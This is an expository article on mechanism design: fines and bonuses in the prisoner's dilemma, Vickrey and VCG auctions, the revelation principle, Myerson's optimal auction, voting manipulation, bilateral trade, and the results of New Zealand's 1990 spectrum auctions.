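# Steering group behaviour by changing payoffs: classical mechanism design and learned interventions

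## What does it mean to steer a group by changing its payoffs?

Mechanism design is the study, within economics and game theory, of how to choose the rules of an interaction so that people who each pursue their own interest produce a result that somebody wants. Its usual examples are auctions, taxes, fines and voting rules. The designer is the person or body that sets the rules and payments, such as a government, an online platform or an engineer. The participants are the people, firms or programs that act under those rules in their own interest. The designer changes what participants get for doing one thing or another, but leaves the choice to them.

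Classical work assumes that participants calculate correctly and derives the best rule by mathematical proof. Newer work estimates participants' behaviour from data, trains a neural network to find the rule, or does both. Both use the same few concepts, and a game with two participants is enough to introduce most of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a participant, including any payments. The standard example of a game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two arrested robbers, each of whom can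 go free by confessing if the other stays silent.

Two participants, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell below lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, by 2 points if B cooperates and by 1 if B defects. This makes defecting a dominant strategy, an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the others do. B has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all lose when everyone does, as in overfishing.

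Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing strategy alone. A participant who switches to cooperating while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either participant can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Dominance is a more reliable basis for prediction than equilibrium because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the case for defecting requires only that each participant know their own payoffs. An equilibrium generally holds only if each participant expects the others to play their part in it.

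### The price of a fine and the price of a bonus

Suppose a designer can fine anyone who defects. With a fine of *f*, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − *f*, while cooperating yields 3. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − *f*, while cooperating yields 0. If *f* is greater than 2, cooperating is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. Both participants then cooperate and get 3 each, and neither pays the fine.

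A fine of 1.5 is too small to make cooperation dominant, although defection is no longer dominant either. A player still does better by defecting against a cooperator (3.5 instead of 3), but now does better by cooperating against a defector (0 instead of −0.5). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and the designer cannot predict from the payoffs alone which player will cooperate.

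A bonus *b* for cooperating must also exceed 2, because cooperating yields 3 + *b* against 5 if the other player cooperates, and *b* against 1 if the other player defects. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, showed that a rational participant's decision generally depends only on the sum of the rewards and punishments. If both players cooperate, each collects the bonus, so the designer pays more than 4 in every round for as long as cooperation lasts. Cooperation raises the pair's combined payoff from 2 to 6, and that gain of 4 is too small to fund the bonuses.

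The gap widens in a larger group. Rewards go to those who cooperate and punishments to those who do not, so as more people cooperate, the cost of rewarding rises and the cost of punishing falls towards zero. Oliver concluded that rewards suit projects that need a few contributors and punishments suit those that need everyone, but warned that punishing can create hostility and disrupt the cooperation it enforces.

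Could a cleverer bonus cost less? Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, analysed a designer who can promise payments but cannot fine anyone or alter the game in any other way. They proved that the lowest price of making an outcome *z* dominant is

$$k(z)=\sum_{i}\max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big)$$

Here *U* is a participant's payoff, *x* is any action open to participant *i*, and *z* with the subscript −*i* means that the others keep to their part. The formula is the sum of what each participant would gain by deviating alone. For mutual cooperation in the table above, that is 2 + 2 = 4, or slightly more if the designer wants cooperating to be strictly better in every case. No scheme of promises can achieve a lower total.

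The formula gives zero when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two users choosing between a fast and a slow line. A user alone on the fast line gets 6 and a user alone on the slow line gets 4, but if both pick the same line, each gets half of that line's payoff. The designer promises the first user 10 if both choose fast, and the second user 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now dominant for the first user and slow for the second, so they choose different lines and the designer pays neither promise. A designer whose promises are believed can therefore select one equilibrium among several without spending anything. Moving a group to an outcome that is not an equilibrium requires actual payments or the power to fine.

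### What the designer has to know

The fine worked because the designer knew the payoffs, saw what each participant did, and correctly predicted how they would choose. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

The designer needs to know the payoffs to set a fine that works. If a lone defector gets 6 rather than 5, a fine of 2.5 leaves 3.5, which still beats the 3 for cooperating, and the scheme fails. Often the designer cannot look these numbers up because they are private values, meaning what an item or outcome is worth to a participant, known only to that participant. Asking may not reveal them either, since participants can gain by misreporting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), explains why with the sale of a piano. It is worth *x* to its owner, Erika, and *y* to a possible buyer, Peter, and a sale benefits both whenever *y*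 is greater than *x*. Suppose both name a price at the same time and, if Peter's is higher, trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, every sale that benefits both would happen. But Erika does better by asking for a little more than *x*, because she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a higher price on the rest. For the same reason, Peter does better by offering a little less than *y*.

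If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with linear bidding the two trade only when *y* exceeds *x* by at least a quarter. Seven sixteenths of the worthwhile sales don't happen, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16 per cent of the possible gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other arrangement with voluntary participation does better in this case.

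The piano sale and the fine for defecting are both mechanisms, rules that turn participants' actions or reports into outcomes and payments. Some mechanisms give participants no reason to shade their reports. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Theorists call such a mechanism strategy-proof.

How accurately the designer can observe behaviour matters as much as the payoffs do. Suppose inspectors catch only half of all defections. The fine must then exceed 4 to deter participants who care only about their average payoff. If the inspectors also fine one cooperator in ten by mistake, the fine must exceed 5, and cooperators lose more than half a point per round on average. The case in which nobody ever pays the fine assumes perfect inspection. It also assumes that participants believe the designer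 will do what it announces, an assumption Monderer and Tennenholtz state explicitly for their promised payments.

A designer's behavioural model is an account of how participants will act under a given rule. In the classical version, the rational model, participants choose whatever maximises their own payoff. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, ran an experiment in which people in groups of six decided whether to give up 10 units so that the other five could share 20. Keeping the units was the dominant strategy, meaning that it left a person better off whatever the others did. The experimenters then either fined those who kept the units 5 units or paid those who gave them up 5 units, amounts deliberately set too low to change the dominant strategy. A designer who trusted the rational model would therefore have expected neither measure to have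 any effect. People gave in 15 per cent of their decisions with no incentive, 32 per cent with the bonus and 55 per cent with the fine. Each figure rests on only 24 people, and giving still declined over the ten rounds.

### Where the field came from

The field's central definition comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. This let economists compare markets with any other arrangement on equal terms, whereas earlier theorists had mostly studied when markets work well. In 1972 Hurwicz added the concept of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible when reporting the truth is in each participant's interest. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

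A second line of research began in Moscow in 1969, when V. N. Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences started what he called the theory of active systems. It studied organisations in which a manager draws up plans for subordinates who have their own goals and know things the manager does not. Under Burkov's "fair play principle", the manager gives each subordinate whichever plan on a menu would suit them best if their report were true. The subordinate's own report cannot alter the menu, so they have nothing to gain by lying.

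Novikov, whose school continues Burkov's, finds in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) that the two traditions differ more in vocabulary than in mathematics, and that in their early years neither cited the other. Western economists even analysed the Soviet system of production targets and bonuses without citing Burkov's group. One lasting difference of substance is that Western theory usually gives the designer a probability distribution over what participants might be like and maximises the average result, while Burkov's school assumed only a range of possibilities and maximised the worst-case result.

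### Two questions about any rule

Researchers may call a mechanism "learned" because they estimated the behavioural model from data or because they found the rule by training. These are separate choices with two options each, and all four combinations exist. The designer can assume a behavioural model, usually the rational one, or fit one to records of how participants acted. In either case, the designer can then derive the rule from the model by proof or calculation, or train it by starting with an adjustable rule, testing it on real or simulated behaviour, and repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score.

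| | Rule derived | Rule trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural model assumed** | The second-price auction | RegretNet, a neural network that designs auctions |
| **Behavioural model fitted** | Yahoo!'s reserve prices for search advertising | A redistribution planner trained on imitations of human players |

A fitted model may take only some of its parts from data, as the Yahoo! case shows. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes how the company used past bids on 461,648 search keywords to estimate what a click was worth to advertisers. It then used a formula derived from Myerson's work to calculate the best reserve price for each keyword, the lowest price at which the company should sell. Yahoo! moved its actual reserve prices roughly half way towards those figures, and revenue rose by about 2.7 per cent against a control group. Only the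 advertisers' values came from data, and to infer them from bids, the company had to assume that advertisers bid as equilibrium theory predicts.

A planner is a trained program that sets payments, allocations or recommendations for a group. The redistribution planner, which shares out the proceeds of a common fund, uses a fuller kind of fitting, because its developers trained it on neural networks that imitate how people had played. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that imitate behaviour from models that infer what participants want and then assume they pursue it. Yahoo!'s approach was closer to the second kind. A fitted model can also describe individuals rather than the whole population. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a planner alongside a model that infers each participant's hidden traits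 from the record of their interactions.

A derived rule comes with a proof that is only as reliable as the behavioural model it assumes. Novikov notes that automated design does not guarantee the best rule, and the same is true of training. People still train rules because even small problems are hard to solve by derivation. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, theorists had only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items by 2025.

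A fitted model also differs from a learning participant, which changes its strategy with experience. The AI Economist, a planner that sets income tax in a simulated economy, has learning participants but no fitted model. Its artificial workers adapt to the taxes they face, and even learned to shift income between tax years, but they maximise a payoff the researchers specified and were not fitted to records of human behaviour. The copied players in the redistribution game are a fitted model, and they do not change while the planner trains. The people who later play under the finished rule do keep learning. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that if these people adapt about as fast as the planner does, the rule will always suit their past behaviour.

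## How can a rule make honesty the best strategy?

Erika and Peter shaded their prices in the piano sale because the final price depended partly on the prices they named. A designer can remove that motive by charging each participant a price that their own report cannot change. The report then determines only whether the participant gets the item at that price, and a participant who reports honestly gets it exactly when it is worth more to them than the price.

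### The second-price auction

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey looked for a sealed-bid auction that would work like an ordinary ascending one. In an ascending auction, bidding stops when the last rival drops out, so the winner pays about what the item was worth to that rival. Vickrey got the same result from sealed bids by selling to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) describes nineteenth-century stamp sales that used this rule, but Vickrey supplied the argument for bidding honestly.

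Take a bidder to whom the item is worth 10, and compare three bids.

| Bid | Highest rival bid is 7 | Highest rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loses, gains 0 | Loses, gains 0 |
| 10 (honest) | Wins, pays 7, gains 3 | Loses, gains 0 |
| 14 | Wins, pays 7, gains 3 | Wins, pays 12, loses 2 |

If a rival bids 7, every bid above 7 wins at a price of 7, so bidding less than the item's value of 10 saves nothing, and a bid of 5 loses the auction and misses a gain of 3. If the rival bids 12, the bidder can win only by paying more than the item is worth.

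The general proof uses the same two cases. The bidder's value is *v* and the highest rival bid is *r*. If *r* is below *v*, every bid above *r* gains *v* − *r* and every bid below *r* gains nothing. If *r* is above *v*, every bid above *r* makes a loss and every bid below *r* gains nothing. Bidding *v* gives the better result in both cases. If *r* equals *v*, the bidder gains nothing whatever the bid. Bidding *v* is therefore a dominant strategy.

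This proof holds whatever the rivals are willing to pay and whether or not they bid sensibly. It does require bidders to know what the item is worth to them and to understand the argument, and people often don't understand it. Vickrey also assumed that bidders don't collude. If the item is worth 10 to one bidder and 8 to the only other, the second can agree to bid nothing, and the two can share the 8 that the first would otherwise have paid.

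Under the more familiar first-price rule, winners pay their own bids, so a bidder who bids their full value can never gain. How far below their value they should bid depends on how their rivals bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival always bids half of their value. A bidder with value *v* who bids *b* wins whenever the rival's value is below 2*b*, which happens with probability 2*b*, so the average gain is 2*b*(*v* − *b*). This is largest when *b* is half of *v*. Two bidders who each bid half their value are therefore in a Nash equilibrium. Vickrey found that with *N* bidders, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value in equilibrium.

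To work this out, a bidder has to know how many rivals there are, what they might be willing to pay and how they bid. Vickrey thought one of the main advantages of the second-price rule was that bidders can ignore all of this and concentrate on what the item is worth to them. If the winner instead paid the third-highest bid, bidders would bid somewhat above their values, hoping to win when the second-highest bid exceeds their value but the third-highest does not. The right amount to add would again depend on the rivals.

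Bidders in a second-price auction have to trust the seller. A seller who sees the bids before the sale closes can add a fake bid just below the highest. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party collect and certify the bids, and that the seller show the winner the bid that set the price.

### Charging participants for the loss they cause

Selling several items at once is harder, because one bidder may want a package while others want single pieces of it. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a related rule for public goods in the early 1970s, and theorists merged it with Vickrey's auction into the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. Participants report what each outcome would be worth to them. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others:

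$$p_i=\max_{x}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*)$$

Here *x*\* is the outcome the designer picks, and *v*ⱼ is the value participant *j* reports for an outcome. The first sum is the highest total value the others could have had if participant *i* had stayed away. The second is the total they get with *i* present. When there is only one item for sale, the winner deprives the runner-up of it and so pays the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's auction.

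Suppose A offers 10 for two items together and nothing for either alone, B offers 6 for the first, and C offers 7 for the second. Selling to B and C creates a value of 13, against 10 from selling to A. Without B, both items would go to A, for a value of 10. With B present, the others get only C's 7, so B pays 10 − 7 = 3. By the same reasoning, C pays 10 − 6 = 4. The seller collects 7 in total, although A offered 10.

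Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy. A participant's payoff is the true value of the outcome to them, plus the value the others report for it, minus a number that depends only on the others' reports. The designer picks the outcome that maximises the sum of all reported values. If the participant reports honestly, the designer maximises what the participant wants maximised, so a false report can lower the participant's payoff but never raise it.

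Theorists proved in 1979 that, under weak conditions, VCG is the only direct-report mechanism that is strategy-proof, always picks the most valuable outcome, and neither charges nor pays the losers. A designer who insists on all of these properties has to accept VCG's revenue, which can be very low.

In the example, as long as B and C win and neither bids more than 10, B pays 10 minus C's bid and C pays 10 minus B's bid, so when one raises their bid, the other pays less. If both bid 10, both pay nothing, and together they save 7. Strategy-proofness doesn't rule this out, because it means only that neither can profit by exaggerating alone. Even if the items were worth only 4 each to B and C, so that honest bids would give both to A, B and C could still bid 10 each and get them for free. A single buyer who wanted both items could do the same by registering under two names.

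Honest bidding can cause the same problem. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one firm is willing to pay 2 billion dollars for a pair of spectrum licences, and two other firms are each willing to pay 2 billion for a single licence. VCG gives those two firms a licence each, and the government collects nothing. If one of them had not bid, the government would have collected 2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this lack of revenue a decisive reason not to use VCG in most practical applications.

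The trouble comes from A's all-or-nothing demand. If A would instead pay 5 for either item and 10 for both, B and C would each displace A from one item and pay 5, and bidding 10 would not lower either payment. Ausubel and Milgrom report that these weaknesses never arise when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, which roughly means that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. If even one bidder does not treat them as substitutes, all of the weaknesses can return, depending on the other bidders' values.

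### The revelation principle

Under VCG, participants report their private values directly. Under other mechanisms, they may haggle, bid in rounds or shade their offers. By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, one in which participants simply report their private information, that has honest reporting as an equilibrium and produces the same outcomes. A designer looking for the best rule therefore needs to compare only direct mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, rather than every possible game.

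*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gives the proof in a paragraph. It starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which a participant with value *v* takes the action *s*(*v*). The designer then builds a new mechanism that asks each participant for their value, uses *s* to find the action for the reported value, and enters that action into the old mechanism on their behalf. If everyone reports honestly, the old mechanism receives the same actions and produces the same outcome as before.

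Suppose a participant with value *v* could gain by reporting *w* while the others stay honest. The designer would then enter *s*(*w*) for them. But the participant could have taken the action *s*(*w*) in the old mechanism, against the same behaviour by the others, and gained just as much by what Myerson calls "lying to himself". This contradicts the assumption that the original strategies were an equilibrium.

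For the piano sale, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, start from the equilibrium in which Erika asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4 and Peter offers two thirds of his value plus 1/12. If the piano is worth 0.2 to her and 0.8 to him, she asks for about 0.38, he offers about 0.62, and they trade at 0.50. In the equivalent direct mechanism, Erika and Peter report their true values, *x* and *y*. They trade if *y* exceeds *x* by at least a quarter, at a price of (*x* + *y* + 0.5)/3, which is again 0.50. Neither has a reason to shade their report, because the rule already makes the adjustment they would have made themselves.

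The direct version produces no better trades than the haggling did, but it helps theorists prove limits. If no mechanism with honest reporting can achieve a result in equilibrium, no other mechanism can either, so theorists need to search only the ones with honest reporting.

The proof assumes that participants play the equilibrium the designer started from. If the original strategies were dominant, honest reporting is also dominant in the new mechanism. Otherwise, honest reporting is best only for a participant who expects the others to be honest, and the new mechanism may have other equilibria in which everybody lies.

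Myerson gives an example in which this matters a great deal. Two bidders each value an item at either 10 or 100, and their values tend to match: both are high with probability 1/3, both are low with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. The seller announces these terms:

- If both report 100, one of them, chosen at random, buys the item for 100.
- If only one reports 100, that bidder buys it for 100 and the other pays 30 for nothing.
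- If both report 10, the seller pays 15 to one of them, and gives the other the item and 5 in cash.

A bidder who expects an honest rival cannot gain by lying. When both are honest, the seller earns 70 on average, the full expected value of the item to whichever bidder values it more. But it is also an equilibrium for both bidders to report 10 whatever their true values, in which case the seller gives the item away and pays out 20 every time. Myerson notes that other payments achieve the same revenue with honesty as the only equilibrium, so this fault can be fixed, but the revelation principle alone gives the designer no reason to look for it.

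*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that the difficulty is general. The principle can hold in every environment only if the designer assumes that participants will play whichever equilibrium suits the designer best, so the paper calls it a "principle of optimism". In Novikov's terms, the principle delivers partial implementation, which means that at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome. Full implementation requires the equilibria to produce the desired outcomes and no others. Burkov's school evaluated a mechanism separately by its best and its worst equilibrium for the manager.

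*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the principle does not guarantee that the honest mechanism is simple, fast or even computable. The principle can also fail when participants' true circumstances limit what they can do, which *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) describes as partial verification. For example, an applicant without a degree cannot produce a degree certificate. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version of the principle for AI agents that builds such limits into the reports they can make.

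### Why different auctions earn the same

The revelation principle allowed Myerson to describe any auction by two functions of the bidders' reports: who gets the item and how much each bidder pays. The requirement of honesty ties the two together. Let *Q*(*v*) be the probability that a bidder with value *v* wins, and *U*(*v*) that bidder's average payoff. Someone with value *v* who reports *s* wins as often as a bidder with value *s* and pays as much, but enjoys the item by *v* − *s* more. Honesty is an equilibrium only if this is no improvement:

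$$U(v)\;\ge\;U(s)+(v-s)\,Q(s)$$

The same must hold with *v* and *s* exchanged. Taken together, for values that lie very close to each other, the two conditions force *U* to rise at exactly the rate *Q*. If the lowest possible value is 0, then

$$U(v)=U(0)+\int_0^v Q(s)\,ds$$

Once the designer has settled who wins in each case and what a bidder with the lowest value gets, the bidders' average payoffs and the seller's average revenue are fixed too. This is the revenue equivalence theorem. Two auctions that match on both points earn the seller the same amount on average, even if their payment rules look completely different.

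The two auctions described above illustrate this. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, both auctions give the item to the bidder who values it more, and a bidder with value 0 gets nothing from either. In the second-price auction, the seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. In the first-price auction, the seller receives half of the higher value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the average revenue is again 1/3. Vickrey worked this out for uniform values, and Myerson later showed that it is one case of a general result. The price still varies more from sale to sale under the second-price rule, where its variance with two bidders is four times as high.

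The theorem assumes that bidders care only about their average payoff, that their values are independent, that they play the equilibrium, and that the auctions being compared always pick the same winner. Vickrey examined a case where the last condition fails. One bidder's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while everybody knows the other's value. The first-price rule then sometimes gives the item to the bidder who values it less. This rule earns the seller more than the second-price rule if the known value is above about 0.43, and less if it is below.

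### Myerson's optimal auction

If average revenue depends on who gets the item, a seller who wants to earn more has to change who gets it, and may have to keep it in some cases. Myerson worked out exactly when, using a quantity that theorists now call the virtual value:

$$\psi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

*F*(*v*) is the probability that a bidder's value is *v* or less, and *f*(*v*) is the density of values at *v*. The fraction reflects the revenue the seller gives up to keep bidders honest. If the seller is willing to sell to a bidder with value *v*, every bidder with a higher value can pretend to have value *v*, so the seller has to leave each of them enough profit that they gain nothing by pretending. Myerson proved that if a bidder with the lowest value expects no profit, average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, counting zero when there is no sale. The seller should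 therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and only if that virtual value exceeds what the item is worth to the seller.

For values uniform between 0 and 1, *F*(*v*) is *v* and *f*(*v*) is 1, so the virtual value is 2*v* − 1. A bidder with value 0.7 contributes 0.4 to revenue. A bidder with value 0.3 contributes −0.4, because being willing to sell to such bidders reduces what the seller collects from higher-value bidders by more than it brings in. If the item is worth nothing to the seller, the cutoff is *v* = 1/2, where the virtual value is zero, and the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

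The revenue with two bidders follows from three cases. With probability 1/4 both values are below 1/2 and the seller keeps the item. With probability 1/2 exactly one value is above 1/2, and that bidder pays the reserve price. With probability 1/4 both are above 1/2, and the winner pays the lower of the two, which averages 2/3. Altogether

$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{5}{12}$$

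The reserve price raises the seller's average revenue by a quarter, from 1/3 to 5/12. The bidders lose more than the seller gains. Their combined average payoff falls from 1/3 to 1/6, partly because they pay more and partly because the item goes unsold one time in four even though somebody wanted it. A government that wants a licence to go to the bidder who values it most should therefore choose different rules from a company that sells advertising space for profit, even if they face identical bidders.

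The reserve price is the same for any number of bidders. With a single bidder, the auction becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. The reserve matters less with more bidders, because each additional bidder halves the chance that all bids fall below it.

When bidders' values come from different distributions, the optimal auction may not sell to the bidder who values the item most. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and another's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2*v* − 1 and 2*v* − 2. If the first bidder values the item at 0.8 and the second at 1.2, the first wins, because its virtual value is 0.6 and the second's is 0.4. This handicap discourages the stronger bidder from understating its value. The simple version of the rule requires virtual values to rise with true values. When they do not, Myerson's general solution treats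 values within certain ranges alike and breaks ties at random.

Setting the reserve price that maximizes revenue requires knowing the distribution of the bidders' values, which Yahoo! had to estimate from past bids. A plain second-price auction doesn't need this information. Myerson repeated the usual warning of "garbage-in, garbage-out" about such estimates. When values are private, a wrong estimate can greatly reduce revenue, but honest bidding stays dominant because bidders cannot influence the reserve. For example, if two bidders' values are in fact uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, a reserve of 1/2 earns nothing, while an auction without a reserve would earn 1/6 on average.

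### Voting without payments

VCG and the optimal auction both use payments to make honesty the best strategy. In many group decisions, such as elections, the designer cannot charge anyone, so honesty is much harder to secure.

Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* shows that a voter can gain by lying under the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. Suppose voter 1 prefers *a*, then *b*, then *c*, and two other voters prefer *c*, then *b*, then *a*. If everyone votes honestly, *a* gets 5 points, *b* gets 6 and *c* gets 7, so voter 1's least favourite option wins. If voter 1 instead ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, then *b* and *c* tie on 7 points. If ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet, *b* wins, which voter 1 prefers to *c*.

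Other voting rules can also reward voters for misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins, under three conditions: at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking of the options, and the rule always names a single winner without using chance.

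Bonanno proves the case of two voters and three options, *x*, *y* and *z*, assuming that an option wins whenever both voters rank it first. Suppose voter 1 ranks them *x*, *y*, *z* and voter 2 ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. If *z* won, voter 1 could make *y* win by claiming to rank it first, since both ballots would then have *y* on top. Voter 1 prefers *y* to *z*, so honesty would not be the best strategy. Either *x* or *y* must therefore win.

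Suppose the winner is *x*. This is voter 2's worst option, so voter 2 would switch to any ballot that produced a different winner. Since the rule is strategy-proof, no such ballot exists, so *x* wins whatever voter 2 submits. It must also win when voter 1 ranks the options *x*, *z*, *y*, because a voter with that ranking could otherwise submit *x*, *y*, *z* and get *x*. Similar steps for the other rankings show that *y* wins whenever voter 1 puts *y* first, and likewise for *z*, so voter 1 is a dictator. If the winner at the start had been *y*, the same argument would show that voter 2 is the dictator.

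The theorem guarantees only that somebody can sometimes gain by lying, without showing how often. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues proved that, with three options, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of gaining under any rule that is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners.

A designer can make honesty the best strategy only by giving up one of the conditions. With two options, majority voting is strategy-proof. If the rule can use chance, the designer can draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody then has a reason to lie, but the winner may be an option that nearly everyone dislikes.

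The most useful way around this problem is to restrict the preferences that voters can have. Suppose a committee is setting a budget, and each member has an ideal figure and likes other figures less the further they are from it on either side. If the designer picks the median of the reported figures, reporting honestly is each member's best strategy, whatever the others report. With ideal figures of 10, 20 and 60, the result is 20. The member who wants 60 cannot raise the result by reporting 100, and could change it only by reporting less than 20, which would lower it. Novikov finds that Burkov's school and Western theorists both arrived at generalised versions of this rule.

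VCG avoids the theorem's conclusion in the same way. It assumes that everyone would rather pay less, and that a unit of money is worth the same to a participant whatever the outcome. These assumptions exclude most of the rankings the theorem requires.

### Trade without a subsidy

Vickrey designed a marketing agency that would get honest reports from the buyers and sellers of a commodity, but found that it would have to pay the sellers more than it collected from the buyers. He doubted that such a scheme could ever justify its cost.

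Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the cost is unavoidable even for one seller and one buyer, and even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium and need not be dominant. No mechanism can meet all four of these demands:

- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own value.
- Nobody outside the sale contributes money.
- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

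The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere within its own range, that the ranges overlap, and that both sides care only about their average gain in money.

The payoff formula from the auctions explains why. Suppose Erika's and Peter's values are both uniform between 0 and 1. If they trade whenever *y* exceeds *x*, Peter trades with probability *y*, so his average payoff must be at least *y*²/2 for honesty to be his best strategy. This equals the whole average gain from trade, *y* − *x*, available to a buyer with his value. By the same calculation, Erika must also receive the whole gain. Each of them must receive 1/6 on average, but the sale creates only 1/6 in total, so somebody else has to contribute the other 1/6. Under the VCG payments, Peter pays *x*, Erika receives *y*, and the designer covers the difference.

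Dropping any one of the demands makes the others achievable. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that allow efficient trade without a subsidy, but some participants would have preferred not to take part. The assumptions about values matter too. If the item is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probabilities, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. This no longer holds if every value in between has even a small probability. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that money is worth the same to people with and without the item, and find that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect payoffs too strongly.

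Otherwise the designer has to accept that some worthwhile sales will not happen. Splitting the difference is the best rule for Erika and Peter, but it relies on both of them playing the equilibrium. A fixed price of 1/2, which each can only accept or refuse, makes honesty a dominant strategy but captures 75 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 84 per cent for splitting the difference. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that, in a much wider class of cases, a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

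A designer with other aims will give up more trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the best rule for a broker who controls the sale and wants to maximise their own profit. Under that rule, Peter and Erika trade only if his value exceeds hers by at least a half. This happens in one case out of eight, compared with nine out of thirty-two under the rule that is best for the two of them.

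## What have real auctions shown about designing for strategic bidders?

Vickrey's proof covers the sale of a single item to bidders who know what it is worth to them. When governments began selling radio spectrum around 1990, they had many licences to sell at once, and a licence's value to a company depended on which others it won. The sellers used what they could of the theory and learned what it had left out from how companies bid.

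### New Zealand's second-price sale

In 1990 the New Zealand government, advised by the consulting firm NERA, sold spectrum rights by sealed bids under the second-price rule. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, reports the results for seven nearly identical television licences. Added up for each winner, in thousands of New Zealand dollars, they were:

| Winner | Licences won | Total of winning bids | Total paid |
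|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 4 | 8,038 | 1,604 |
| United Christian Broadcast | 1 | 685 | 401 |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 1 | 401 | 100 |
| BCL | 1 | 255 | 200 |

Together, the winners paid about a quarter of what they had bid. In the most extreme case, a firm bid $100,000 and paid $6. The consultants had projected revenue of $250 million, but the government collected $36 million.

The same firms would have bid less if they had expected to pay their own bids, so a large gap between bid and price does not prove that the rule failed. Prices were low because competition was weak and, as McAfee notes in *Auction Design for the Real World*, the government had set no reserve price. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990), the official record of another tender that year, lists sixteen bids for one lot. The highest was 307,700 dollars and the second highest was 45,000,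 while ten were below 1,000 and one was zero.

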